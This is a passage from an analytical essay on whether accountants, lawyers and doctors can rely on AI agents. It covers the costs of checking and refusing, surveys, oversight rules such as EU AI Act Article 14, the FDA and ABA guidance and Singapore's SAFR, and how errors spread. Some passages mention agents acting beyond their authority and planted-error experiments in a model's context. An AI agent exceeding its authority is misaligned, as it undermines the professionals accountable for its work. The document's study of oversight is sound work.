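Some mistakes take more work to catch than others. A lawyer can catch an invented court case by searching a legal database. Omissions, such as a missing precedent or a detail left out of a clinical note, are harder to catch, and Williams argues that the only way to find them is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

Checking for omissions may well take as much effort as doing the work. But a reviewer does not have to redo all of it. In the invoice job, a new search for the tax rule would have been enough.

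An invented case shows how much depends on the price of the check. A tool saves 400 in 99% of uses and costs 30,000 in the other 1%. On average, each use gains

0.99 × 400 − 0.01 × 30,000 = 396 − 300 = 96

Someone who turns the tool down gives up an average of 96 per use to avoid a small chance of a large loss. Economists use the term risk aversion for preferring a safer option with a worse average result. It can be sensible, because the same loss hurts some people much more than others.

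A common way to model this is to value money by its logarithm, which makes a loss weigh more heavily on someone who has less. For a person who starts with W, one use of the tool is worth the same as a certain gain or loss c, where

ln(W + c) = 0.99 ln(W + 400) + 0.01 ln(W − 30,000)

With W = 50,000, c is about −64, so this person should refuse. With W = 1,000,000, c is about 91. A firm can therefore be right to want the tool while an employee who would bear the loss herself is right to refuse it.

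Now suppose that a check costs 100 per use and stops nine in ten of the failures before they do any damage. The average loss falls from 300 to 30, and the average gain rises to

396 − 30 − 100 = 266

| | Average gain per use | Worth to a person with 50,000 | Worth to a firm with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool without the check | 96 | −64 | 91 |
| Tool with the check | 266 | 250 | 266 |

With the check, the cautious employee should want the tool almost as much as the firm does, because the risk aversion that led her to refuse the unchecked tool is now a reason to pay for the check. But if the check cost 400, as much as the tool saves, the average result would be a loss of 34 and neither of them should use it. The argument for refusal therefore holds only if checks are expensive or ineffective. Assuming that a check catches nine in ten errors is generous, since reviewers often miss them,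 and money can't fully make up for a lost licence.

### How long a good record has to be

A professional who has used a tool for years without trouble might reasonably check it less. The American Bar Association's guidance on AI, as Williams describes it, allows for this if earlier testing gives a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on the results. It is easy to overestimate how much a clean record shows, though. The invented tool fails once in 100 uses, and the probability that it gets through its first 100 uses without a failure is

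0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a tool failed in 1% of uses, more than a third of the teams that tried it 100 times would see no failures and might stop checking. The chance of a perfect record would fall to about 5% only after about 300 uses.

This also assumes that each use is a separate test and that someone notices the failures. Two hundred invoices that all depend on one choice of tax rule count as only one test of that choice. And if nobody notices that the rule is out of date, the job is recorded as a success.

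An agent's good record may also stop being a reliable guide when the supplier changes the model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed teams that build agents and found that a newer model could break an agent that had worked well with the old one, so some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. An accountant who relies on past performance should check whether she is still using the same version.

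Williams argues that a lawyer needs to know how often an AI tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Studies of legal AI have so far measured how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the failures were or how easily people detect them.

### What refusal costs the client

Refusing an agent also affects people who had no say in the decision. If the accountant's team does the invoices by hand, her client pays for the extra hours. In law, some people may get no help at all. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans receive insufficient help with 92% of their civil legal problems, and notes that many people who represent themselves in court have only a language model to turn to. A lawyer who refuses an agent and therefore takes on fewer clients may protect herself from a mistake but leave other people to rely on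 a chatbot with no lawyer to check it.

Refusing the software may not protect professionals either. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that under US malpractice law, physicians bear responsibility whether they follow a harmful AI recommendation or ignore a helpful one. A New York state bar task force has raised the possibility of a duty to use AI.

This objection assumes that the agent's work would have been good enough to help, but a court filing that cites invented cases can leave a client worse off. The objection is also much weaker against a professional who accepts AI under close control. One participant in the healthcare interviews described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses electrodes implanted in the brain. The assistant cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five per patient, and the clinician still reviewed the changes before they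 took effect.

### What people say they want

Most of the evidence on attitudes to AI agents comes from asking people what they want, and many of those people do not sign professional work themselves.

The toxicologic pathologists come closest to arguing for refusal themselves. They wanted to be able to verify each step of an AI system's reasoning, and they considered it critical to be able to intervene and to correct or reject its output at every stage. Several had used AI tools that made up references. Yet Rajpoot and colleagues write that these barriers "do not suggest rejection of the technology". The pathologists proposed trying agents first on early research not covered by the rules for regulated laboratory studies.

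Histofy, a company that develops AI for pathology, hosted the discussion as a closed session at the specialists' annual meeting in Chicago in June 2025. Six of the report's 17 authors work at Histofy. The report doesn't include vote counts or the number of participants who held each view. Histofy has an obvious interest in the finding that pathologists want agents with good controls rather than no agents, although that doesn't make the finding wrong.

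In healthcare interviews, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues spoke to 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, most of them researchers, developers or executives. A professor of biomedical engineering said that a surgeon may not trust a tool because "at the end of the day, they are on the hook". The head of a start-up said that clinicians "want determinism", and a doctoral student said that verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation. These remarks support the argument, and the interviewees knew the field well, but much of what they said about clinicians was second-hand.

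Elsayed and Jones surveyed 370 executives who take part in decisions about AI governance. When asked what they would need to trust agents, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on actions that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The paper also reports that 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but this figure can't be compared with the other two because it leaves out executives who rated oversight as critical. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and they describe the method of the survey and the ten accompanying interviews in a single sentence. The survey is weak evidence that executives want controls on agents, and it has little bearing on whether an accountant would refuse to use an agent.

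The largest of these studies gives the least evidence that workers generally refuse AI agents. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Participants rated tasks from their own jobs after the survey prompted them to think about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. For 46.1% of the 844 tasks, the average answer favoured letting an agent do the whole task. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent.

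*What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of this survey from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that 45% of workers doubt the accuracy and reliability of AI. But in the paper, the 45% refers only to the 28% of participants who voiced concerns when they described how they would use AI, or about 13% of everyone surveyed. Even that figure is approximate, because a language model sorted the spoken answers into topics.

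The researchers also looked for personal characteristics associated with wanting more automation. People with more than ten years' experience wanted slightly more than relative newcomers did. Having a professional degree, such as one in medicine or law, made no detectable difference after adjusting for other characteristics. One might expect both groups to be more reluctant if being personally answerable for work made people refuse agents. This test is crude, because many experienced workers do not sign anything and some occupations, including tax preparers, had only ten participants.

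Professionals may also be reluctant to use agents for reasons unrelated to accounting for each step. Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology — It’s Psychology* summarises a webinar whose speakers attributed slow adoption to doubts about agents' competence, a lack of trust and discomfort at giving up control. The speakers also said that agents threaten skilled workers' professional identity by doing tasks that only those workers used to do.

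*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* cites experiments by Commerford and colleagues in which auditors were averse to advice from AI. An auditor who receives advice still chooses every step herself, so unpredictable methods can't fully explain her reluctance. In a later experiment, letting auditors provide input affected how much they relied on the AI, but the effect depended on how strongly they believed that outside forces control what happens to them. Some auditors who say they cannot account for an agent's steps may simply dislike taking advice from a machine.

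### What they actually do

Some people have refused to use AI at work, but few of these cases involve a professional refusing an agent. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 people in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria about their use of generative AI. These workers checked drafts and reconstructed missing sources before sending anything to a client, and they did some tasks entirely without AI. They gave up on the tool when repairing its output took more effort than it was worth, which illustrates the premise about the effort of checking. However, the interviews took place in 2023 and concerned tools that wrote drafts on request, not agents.

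Institutions also refuse some AI tools. New York's court system tells its judges and staff that general-purpose AI tools are not suitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents, which work for customers, from customer accounts. These banks could still use agents of their own.

Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. Williams cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in 2025, and a later one in which organisation-wide use was roughly 40% in 2026. Of 112 US federal judges who answered another survey, more than 60% used at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research. In Illinois, 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no use of AI in 2024, and a year later 74% reported using it. These figures don't separate agents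 from chatbots or research tools, so a lawyer who refuses agents but asks a chatbot for a first draft would count as a user.

The healthcare interviews describe agents already in use. Companies have concentrated on billing and on obtaining insurers' approval for treatment, where a mistake is less likely to injure a patient. Participants knew of no fully autonomous system in clinical use, and one described current systems as "0% autonomous" because a physician is always involved. Doctors who use AI this way have accepted the technology but still make the decisions themselves. The experiments on advice do not show how many auditors use or refuse agents in practice.

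Large companies are also cautious. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Capgemini, which found that only 2% of 1,500 large organisations had fully scaled up their use of agents, and that trust in fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year. The 2% figure doesn't show how many companies refuse to use agents, since a company may hold back because of cost or because its old systems are hard to connect.

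The most detailed evidence on how organisations limit their agents comes from Pan and colleagues. They received 306 survey responses from people who build agents, but only 60 of these respondents had systems in full or pilot use and answered the question about steps. Of those 60, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% said it runs fewer than five. The team recruited largely through professional networks and events for agent developers. It collected the data between April and November 2025, so current agents may run for longer.

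The study cannot show how many organisations refused agents, because an organisation that refused would have had no system to report. The developers' answers do not suggest that accountability was their main concern. When asked to rank their challenges, 38% ranked technical performance (which includes reliability) first, 17% compliance and user trust, and 3% transparency and governance. Only 29 people answered that question, and they were engineers, who would not normally have to explain a ledger entry to a regulator.

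Whatever their reasons, most of the teams chose something like the accountant's second option. In 16 of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, people set the order of tasks in advance. One of these systems helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but the agent decides how to carry out each task. Its developers have no quick way to tell whether it handled a case correctly, and may learn of a mistake only after it has cost money or delayed a patient's approval.

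## What laws and professional rules require

The case for refusing an agent rested on the premise that someone who answers for a result must be able to show how she arrived at it. Laws and professional rules determine how much she has to show. A rule could require her to understand every step the software took, or it could require something less, such as a basis for the result that someone can review, a record of the work, supervision, or the power to stop the software. None of the rules below requires her to understand every step, although the standard on audit documentation comes close in some respects.

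### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists some of the purposes in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit assessment, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the administration of justice. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Article 14 would cover an agent that assessed whether a bank's customers could afford a loan, but probably not the accounts team's agent, because invoice review is not on the list.

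Article 14, the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, does not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates for the oversight article. The Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when technical standards appear.

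The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date, though a separate provision applies to public authorities. A bank could therefore keep using a loan agent from 2027 without the safeguards in Article 14. If the supplier later replaced the model inside it, someone would have to decide whether that changed the design significantly.

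*Article 14*, as amended and published online by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (paragraph 1). The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). The oversight must match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, and the developer can build the measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it (paragraph 3). An agent that chooses its own steps should therefore generally need more oversight than a fixed workflow that does the same job.

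Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". If it applied to the invoice agent, it could mean the following:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example from the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | Know that the agent may rely on outdated documents |
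| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Remember that a tidy ledger may still be wrong |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "200 invoices checked" means that the agent opened every file |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the agent's corrections to the ledger |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the agent before it writes to suppliers |

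Paragraph 5 of Article 14 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the system is used for policing, migration, border control or asylum and this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. No other part of Article 14 specifies a particular thing for people to check, and this one covers only the system's result.

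In Article 14, the word "understand" appears only in clause 4(a), where it refers to what the system can and cannot do. An accountant could know that agents sometimes choose outdated guidance without knowing that her own agent had just done so. The duty to enable monitoring might go further, since an overseer can hardly detect unexpected behaviour if she cannot see which sources the agent used. Even on that reading, Article 14 would require only enough information to detect problems, which a developer could provide without showing every step.

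Clause 4(e) is easier to apply to a machine than to office work. If someone stops the invoice agent after it has corrected 90 of the 200 ledger entries, the ledger will contain entries under two different tax rules. Article 14 does not explain what a "safe state" would be for a half-finished task.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an organisation that uses a high-risk system must still ensure that the people who oversee it have the necessary competence. The Omnibus relaxed a more general duty concerning staff knowledge of AI. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but now they must take measures to support it.

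### The US test for software that advises doctors

US law asks more directly whether a professional can check a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

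1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

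Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and the FDA may require the developer to obtain clearance first. Under the law, a doctor can thus rely on software either because she can examine the basis of a recommendation herself or because the FDA regulates the product. In the second case, she relies on it much as she relies on a blood analyser whose workings she could not explain.

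The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 23 days earlier. The FDA lists it as final, but it is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that they explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that they identify the patient information the software needs and warn the doctor when some of it is missing or corrupted.

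Several of the FDA's recommendations would have helped with the invoice agent's mistake. The FDA wants doctors to be able to identify the sources behind a software recommendation, such as a clinical guideline with its date or version. In another of its examples, software that ranks cancer drugs based on published studies gives the doctor the full reports, a summary of each study's strength and an explanation of how the studies were selected. The accountant needed this kind of information about step 1, because a link to the older tax guidance would not show her why the agent had used it instead of the newer guidance.

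The FDA comes closest to asking for an account of the steps when it discusses how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, which it expects to help the doctor understand the recommendation. In its kidney-disease example, the software shows how the patient's information matches the guideline's criteria for each treatment. A doctor who could see that match might not need to read every search that led to it. The FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first, which would be hard to reconcile with requiring the doctor to inspect everything.

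Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its advice independently. The FDA adds that urgency makes people rely more on automated suggestions. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from a few standard measurements could avoid regulation as a device, but the FDA would regulate it if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

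The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) that the FDA's 2022 guidance had placed this limit under the third criterion. The move makes little practical difference, and the FDA still has not explained exactly when a decision becomes "time-critical". This uncertainty matters for agents because a doctor who must review dozens of non-urgent recommendations an hour may have no more time for each than she would in an emergency.

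The FDA also interprets the third criterion to exclude software intended to replace or direct a professional's judgement. An agent that ordered a drug without asking the doctor would presumably fail this criterion, however clearly it explained the order.

### What another auditor must be able to follow

Auditors must leave a file that other auditors can follow. International Standard on Auditing 230 requires enough documentation for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what procedures the auditors carried out, when and how extensively; the results and the evidence; and the significant matters, including the conclusions and the main professional judgements behind them. AS 1215, the US standard for audits of listed companies, has a similar test and also requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

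These standards do not apply when the accounts team corrects its own ledger. But if an audit firm used an agent to test the same 200 invoices, the firm would have to record in its file which invoices the agent tested, what it compared them with and what exceptions it found. If the agent had tested them against the 2023 tax guidance, someone new to the file should be able to find that out.

This demanding rule supports much of the accountant's case for refusal. Even a correct answer would not be enough without supporting evidence, and the firm could not supply that evidence by asking the agent months later what it had done. Under ISA 230, an auditor's spoken explanation can clarify the file but cannot support the work by itself, and there is no obvious reason to trust a model's later explanation more.

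ISA 230 still does not require auditors to document every matter they consider or every judgement they make, which it acknowledges would be neither necessary nor practicable. They also need not keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking. An agent's written reasoning is often similar to those notes, so the firm could probably leave much of it out, but it would have to keep any reasoning that was the only record of which tax guidance the agent had used.

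An audit file has to describe what happened in that audit. Auditors plan their work but change the plan when the evidence surprises them, and the documentation standard allows for that. If an agent tests the invoices in a different order the next year, the new order is not in itself a breach. It becomes a problem if the file does not show a procedure that someone else can follow, or if the new procedure produces weaker evidence.

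AS 1215 is written for work that one person performs and another reviews, so it leaves open whom to record as the performer when an agent did the work. Writing "the agent" would not identify anyone who can answer for the work, and naming the employee who started the agent could suggest that she did the testing herself. The clearest record would name the software, its version and the person responsible for its use.

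### Lawyers who rely on work they did not do

Lawyers' duties put more weight on supervision than on documentation. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adapt. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require lawyers to supervise other lawyers and nonlawyer assistants. In July 2024, the ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, so lawyers also have to check the rules and opinions in their own state.

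Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the tool she uses, but she need not be an expert in the technology. Like clause 4(a) of the EU rule, this requirement concerns the tool in general. The lawyer must also check the tool's output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. She cannot leave a matter that requires professional judgement entirely to the software, and her duty of candour to the court requires her to correct an invented case before she files it.

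The opinion gives an example that is hard to reconcile with a duty to understand every step. A lawyer wants an AI tool to summarise a large number of long contracts. She first tests it on a smaller set, reads those contracts herself and finds the summaries accurate. She might not then need to read all the remaining contracts to verify the results. She has good grounds to rely on the tool, even though she has not checked any step of its work on most of the contracts.

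How far a lawyer can rely on a tool in this way depends on the quality of the test. The contracts in the sample might all be recent, for example, while the rest include older agreements with unfamiliar clauses. Opinion 512 also dealt mainly with tools that draft, summarise or search when a lawyer asks them to. An agent that reads a contract and then writes to the other side creates an additional problem, because the lawyer may not check the letter until after it has been sent.

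Under Rule 5.3, a supervising lawyer can be responsible for an assistant's misconduct if she learns of it while she could still avoid or reduce the harm and does nothing. The rule concerns people, but if the same principle applied to an agent, a lawyer who noticed a mistaken letter in the queue would have to stop it. Even then, the rule would not specify how quickly a lawyer must be able to notice and stop an agent's action.

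The New York courts' policy against general-purpose AI for legal research is stricter about the choice of tool, but a judge could follow it without understanding how an approved tool reached a result.

### Finance regulators on agents

Finance regulators have addressed agents more directly. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, confirms that FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as to any other technology. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system suited to its business, but leaves much of the method to the firm.

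FINRA recognises the problem that worries the accountant. The risks it lists include agents that act beyond their authority and multi-step reasoning that makes results hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track and limit agents' actions and decisions, and where to involve a person. For generative AI in general, its suggestions include keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used and when. These are suggestions, so a firm that didn't follow one of them would not automatically break a rule.

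In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on. He still expects them to become more common and take on more complex and sensitive work. He describes several kinds that firms are beginning to explore, including agents that execute trades, and states that the article creates no new legal requirements.

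*FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, November 2026) reported that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had reminded firms using agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. This does not settle how much of an agent's work a manager must be able to follow.

Singapore has produced the most specific proposal for agents. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it developed with banks and technology firms. SAFR covers agents that take actions themselves. Fintech News Singapore's examples include making payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications.

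Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes how SAFR would work. Before carrying out an action that an agent proposes, the system around the agent must establish what the action is, whether the agent is authorized to take it and how risky it is. The institution keeps records so that people can review what happened and correct it if necessary. Since every proposed action goes through this process, SAFR calls for a fuller record of actions than most of the other rules do.

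Baker McKenzie calls the process a "governance checkpoint", but work does not always pause there for a person. Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance* reports that the framework addresses agents that work too fast for practical human oversight. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes one use, in which agents make routine payments within preset limits. The framework also defines when to involve a person. For the accounts team, such a system might let a small payment through but require the accountant to approve a large one.

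The check might still miss the wrong tax rule. The payment in step 7 could go to a known supplier, for an amount within the agent's limit, and still be wrong because of a document the agent opened in step 1. To catch the error, the check would have to examine the evidence for the payment as well as the agent's authority to make it.

Institutions can also ignore SAFR. Baker McKenzie stresses that SAFR is not regulatory guidance, does not state what supervisors expect, and does not predict future guidance.

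MAS sets out its expectations in separate guidelines, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The first group of expectations takes effect on 7 October 2027, and institutions should meet the rest by 7 October 2028. Boards and senior managers must oversee the risks, and controls should include testing, monitoring and human oversight in proportion to the risk. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would be useful, so its position on them is not final.

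The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that each financial institution must keep an inventory of its AI uses, including the people accountable for them. Risk assessments must consider how much autonomy a system has. Before choosing another company's tool, an institution should consider how transparent and explainable it is. Basic policies may be enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings, which suggests that people are not required to understand every step in all cases.

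### What the rules support

An accountant could use these rules together to argue that a professional needs enough information to judge an agent's result and its basis, a record suited to the work, and a way to intervene where mistakes could do serious harm. No single rule here contains all three requirements, and even together they do not support the stronger claim that professionals must understand each step an agent takes. The accountant could therefore reasonably reject an agent that hid its sources or sent letters before she could stop it, but those objections would not apply to an agent that kept a good record and had a checkpoint before step 6.

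The older rules on auditing and legal ethics may not mention every step because they were written on the assumption that people would take those steps and understand them. This explanation is less convincing for Article 14, the FDA's guidance and SAFR, which were written with AI in mind and still ask for less than an account of every step.

These rules are a minimum, and a client, insurer or employer may ask for more. The rules also use words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", which leave much to judgement. An accountant who followed every rule that applied to her could still miss the old tax guidance, because a right to intervene does not ensure that she will notice the problem.

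| Rule and status in late 2026 | Who is responsible | What must be visible | What the person must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The developer for the design; the organisation using it for competent overseers | The system's capacities and limits, and enough of its operation and output to oversee it | Whether to use, override or reverse the output; whether the system continues |
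| US clinical software exemption; law in force, FDA guidance non-binding | The developer who wants the exemption | The basis of the recommendation, including its sources and any missing patient information | The clinical decision, which remains the professional's |
| ISA 230 and AS 1215; binding where they govern the audit | The auditor and the audit firm | The procedures, evidence, conclusions and significant judgements | The documentation standards set no power to stop or redirect software |
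| ABA Model Rules and Opinion 512; states set the binding rules | The lawyer and her supervisors | The tool's capabilities and limits, and enough of its output for suitable verification | The work before she relies on it, and misconduct by assistants while she can still limit the harm |
| FINRA Rule 3110; in force | The brokerage firm | Whatever reasonable supervision requires; FINRA suggests tracking agents' actions | No specific power over agents; FINRA suggests limits and human involvement |
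| MAS guidelines; expectations apply from October 2027 and October 2028 | The institution, its board and its senior managers | An inventory of AI uses, their risks and the people accountable | Controls suited to the risk, including limits on another company's AI or its replacement |
| SAFR; voluntary | The institution that adopts it | Each proposed action, the authority for it and the assessment of it | Whether an action goes ahead when the system calls for human review |

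## How an early mistake spreads and when to correct it

The accountant's right to step in is more useful early in the invoice agent's work. By the time the agent releases the payments, its bad choice in step 1 has affected dozens of suppliers, even if it made no other mistake.

### One wrong choice, carried through

Suppose the tax rule that changed between 2023 and 2026 applies to 40 of the 200 invoices. Suppliers charged the new, correct tax on 38 of those and still charged the old tax on the other two.

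| Step | What the agent does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the rules | Opens the 2023 guidance | The agent has the wrong rule |
| 2. Extract the figures | Copies them correctly | Nothing new |
| 3. Match them to the contracts | Matches them correctly | Nothing new |
| 4. Decide which differences are errors | Applies the 2023 rule correctly | 38 correct invoices count as errors, and two wrong ones pass |
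| 5. Correct the ledger | Enters the tax that the 2023 rule gives | 40 entries are wrong |
| 6. Write to the suppliers | Describes the ledger accurately | 38 suppliers receive a false complaint |
| 7. Release the payments | Pays what the ledger shows | 40 payments are for the wrong amount |

Only step 1 is wrong in itself. The later steps are correct given what came before them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) captures this distinction with two measures. Step accuracy measures whether a model moved correctly from its last state to the next one, even if the last state was already wrong, while task accuracy measures whether it completed the whole task without a mistake. The invoice agent gets six of its seven steps right by step accuracy but fails on task accuracy.

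Someone who later finds the 40 wrong entries could wrongly conclude that the agent is careless with ledgers and add a check to step 5, which worked properly.

The table also shows when delaying a correction creates extra work. Steps 2 and 3 don't use the tax rule, so the accountant can correct it at any time before step 4 without redoing anything. After step 4 the agent has to repeat its judgements, after step 5 someone has to correct the ledger, and after step 6 someone has to apologise to 38 suppliers.

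### The simple model

The usual way to estimate how mistakes add up is to assume that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that success at one step has no bearing on the next. The probability that all n steps succeed is then

pⁿ

For 50 steps, this gives

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 and 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so one more error per hundred steps lowers the chance of a flawless run from about 61% to about 36%. The formula also gives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to some level s:

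n ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, an agent that is 98% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake. At the same 50% chance, the number of steps rises to about 69 with 99% accuracy and 693 with 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues use this relation to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a step. If the invoice agent gets each of its seven steps right 99% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake 93% of the time. If the 99% refers to single calls to the model and the job takes 200 of them, it does so 13% of the time. A supplier who advertises a "99% accurate" agent should therefore say whether that means per model call, per step or per job.

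The model assumes that accuracy stays constant and each step is independent of the others, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions explicitly, but neither is realistic for the invoice job.

### Mistakes that depend on one another

A single bad choice can cause many mistakes. If the agent judged each of the 40 affected invoices separately, with a 1% chance of error each time, it would get all 40 right in about 67% of runs, and most of the other runs would contain just one wrong entry. If it instead chose one rule for all 40, with a 1% chance of choosing badly, it would get all 40 right in 99% of runs and all 40 wrong in the rest. Both methods average 0.4 wrong entries per run, but failures under a single rule are rarer and much larger.

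It is also easier to find, as long as the reviewer uses the current rule. A random sample of ten of the 200 invoices would include at least one of the 40 about 90% of the time, and one is enough to expose the problem.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, because the agent reads its own earlier output before each new action. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after a correct history but less accurate after a faulty one.

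When the researchers let Qwen3 models reason before answering, the effect disappeared, even with a history made up entirely of wrong answers. This may be because the models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Most current agents reason before they act, so the problem might have largely gone away.

In *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve problems after a conversation in which the model appeared to have already given a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning and 36% on coding. All three models did worse on the spatial problems, including Gemini, which had reasoning switched on. In smaller models, accuracy fell further as the number of earlier wrong answers rose from one to five.

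Each turn in the running-total task named a new word, while the model in the later study faced a question it had apparently already answered wrongly, which makes it easy to repeat the answer. The invoice agent is probably closer to the later study, because every affected invoice raises the same question of which rule applies.

People can cause the same problem. Nam and colleagues found that when the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 39% on the spatial problems and 45% on the coding problems. An accountant who misremembers the rule and gives the agent the wrong version could do as much damage as the old file.

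In both studies the researchers planted the errors, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked similar. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such runs are correct.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports the experiment most like the invoice case. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote down how many records it had handled so far. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to the count once, about 100 records in. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and correctly added one each time, so every later total was ten too high.

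When Serval reminded the model of the true count before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps. The experiment does not show that the model could have found the mistake by itself, or that one reminder would have been enough. In a separate test, a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run, so a long, rambling correction might also do some harm.

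### How often agents repair their own errors

Agents do sometimes correct their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) examined 1,259 traces and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every one. An error counted as repaired if the agent later fixed it without outside help.

In one trace, an agent looking up a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

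| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Share that the agent repaired | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median number of steps to repair | 2 | 3 |
| Longest repair | 78 steps | 48 steps |

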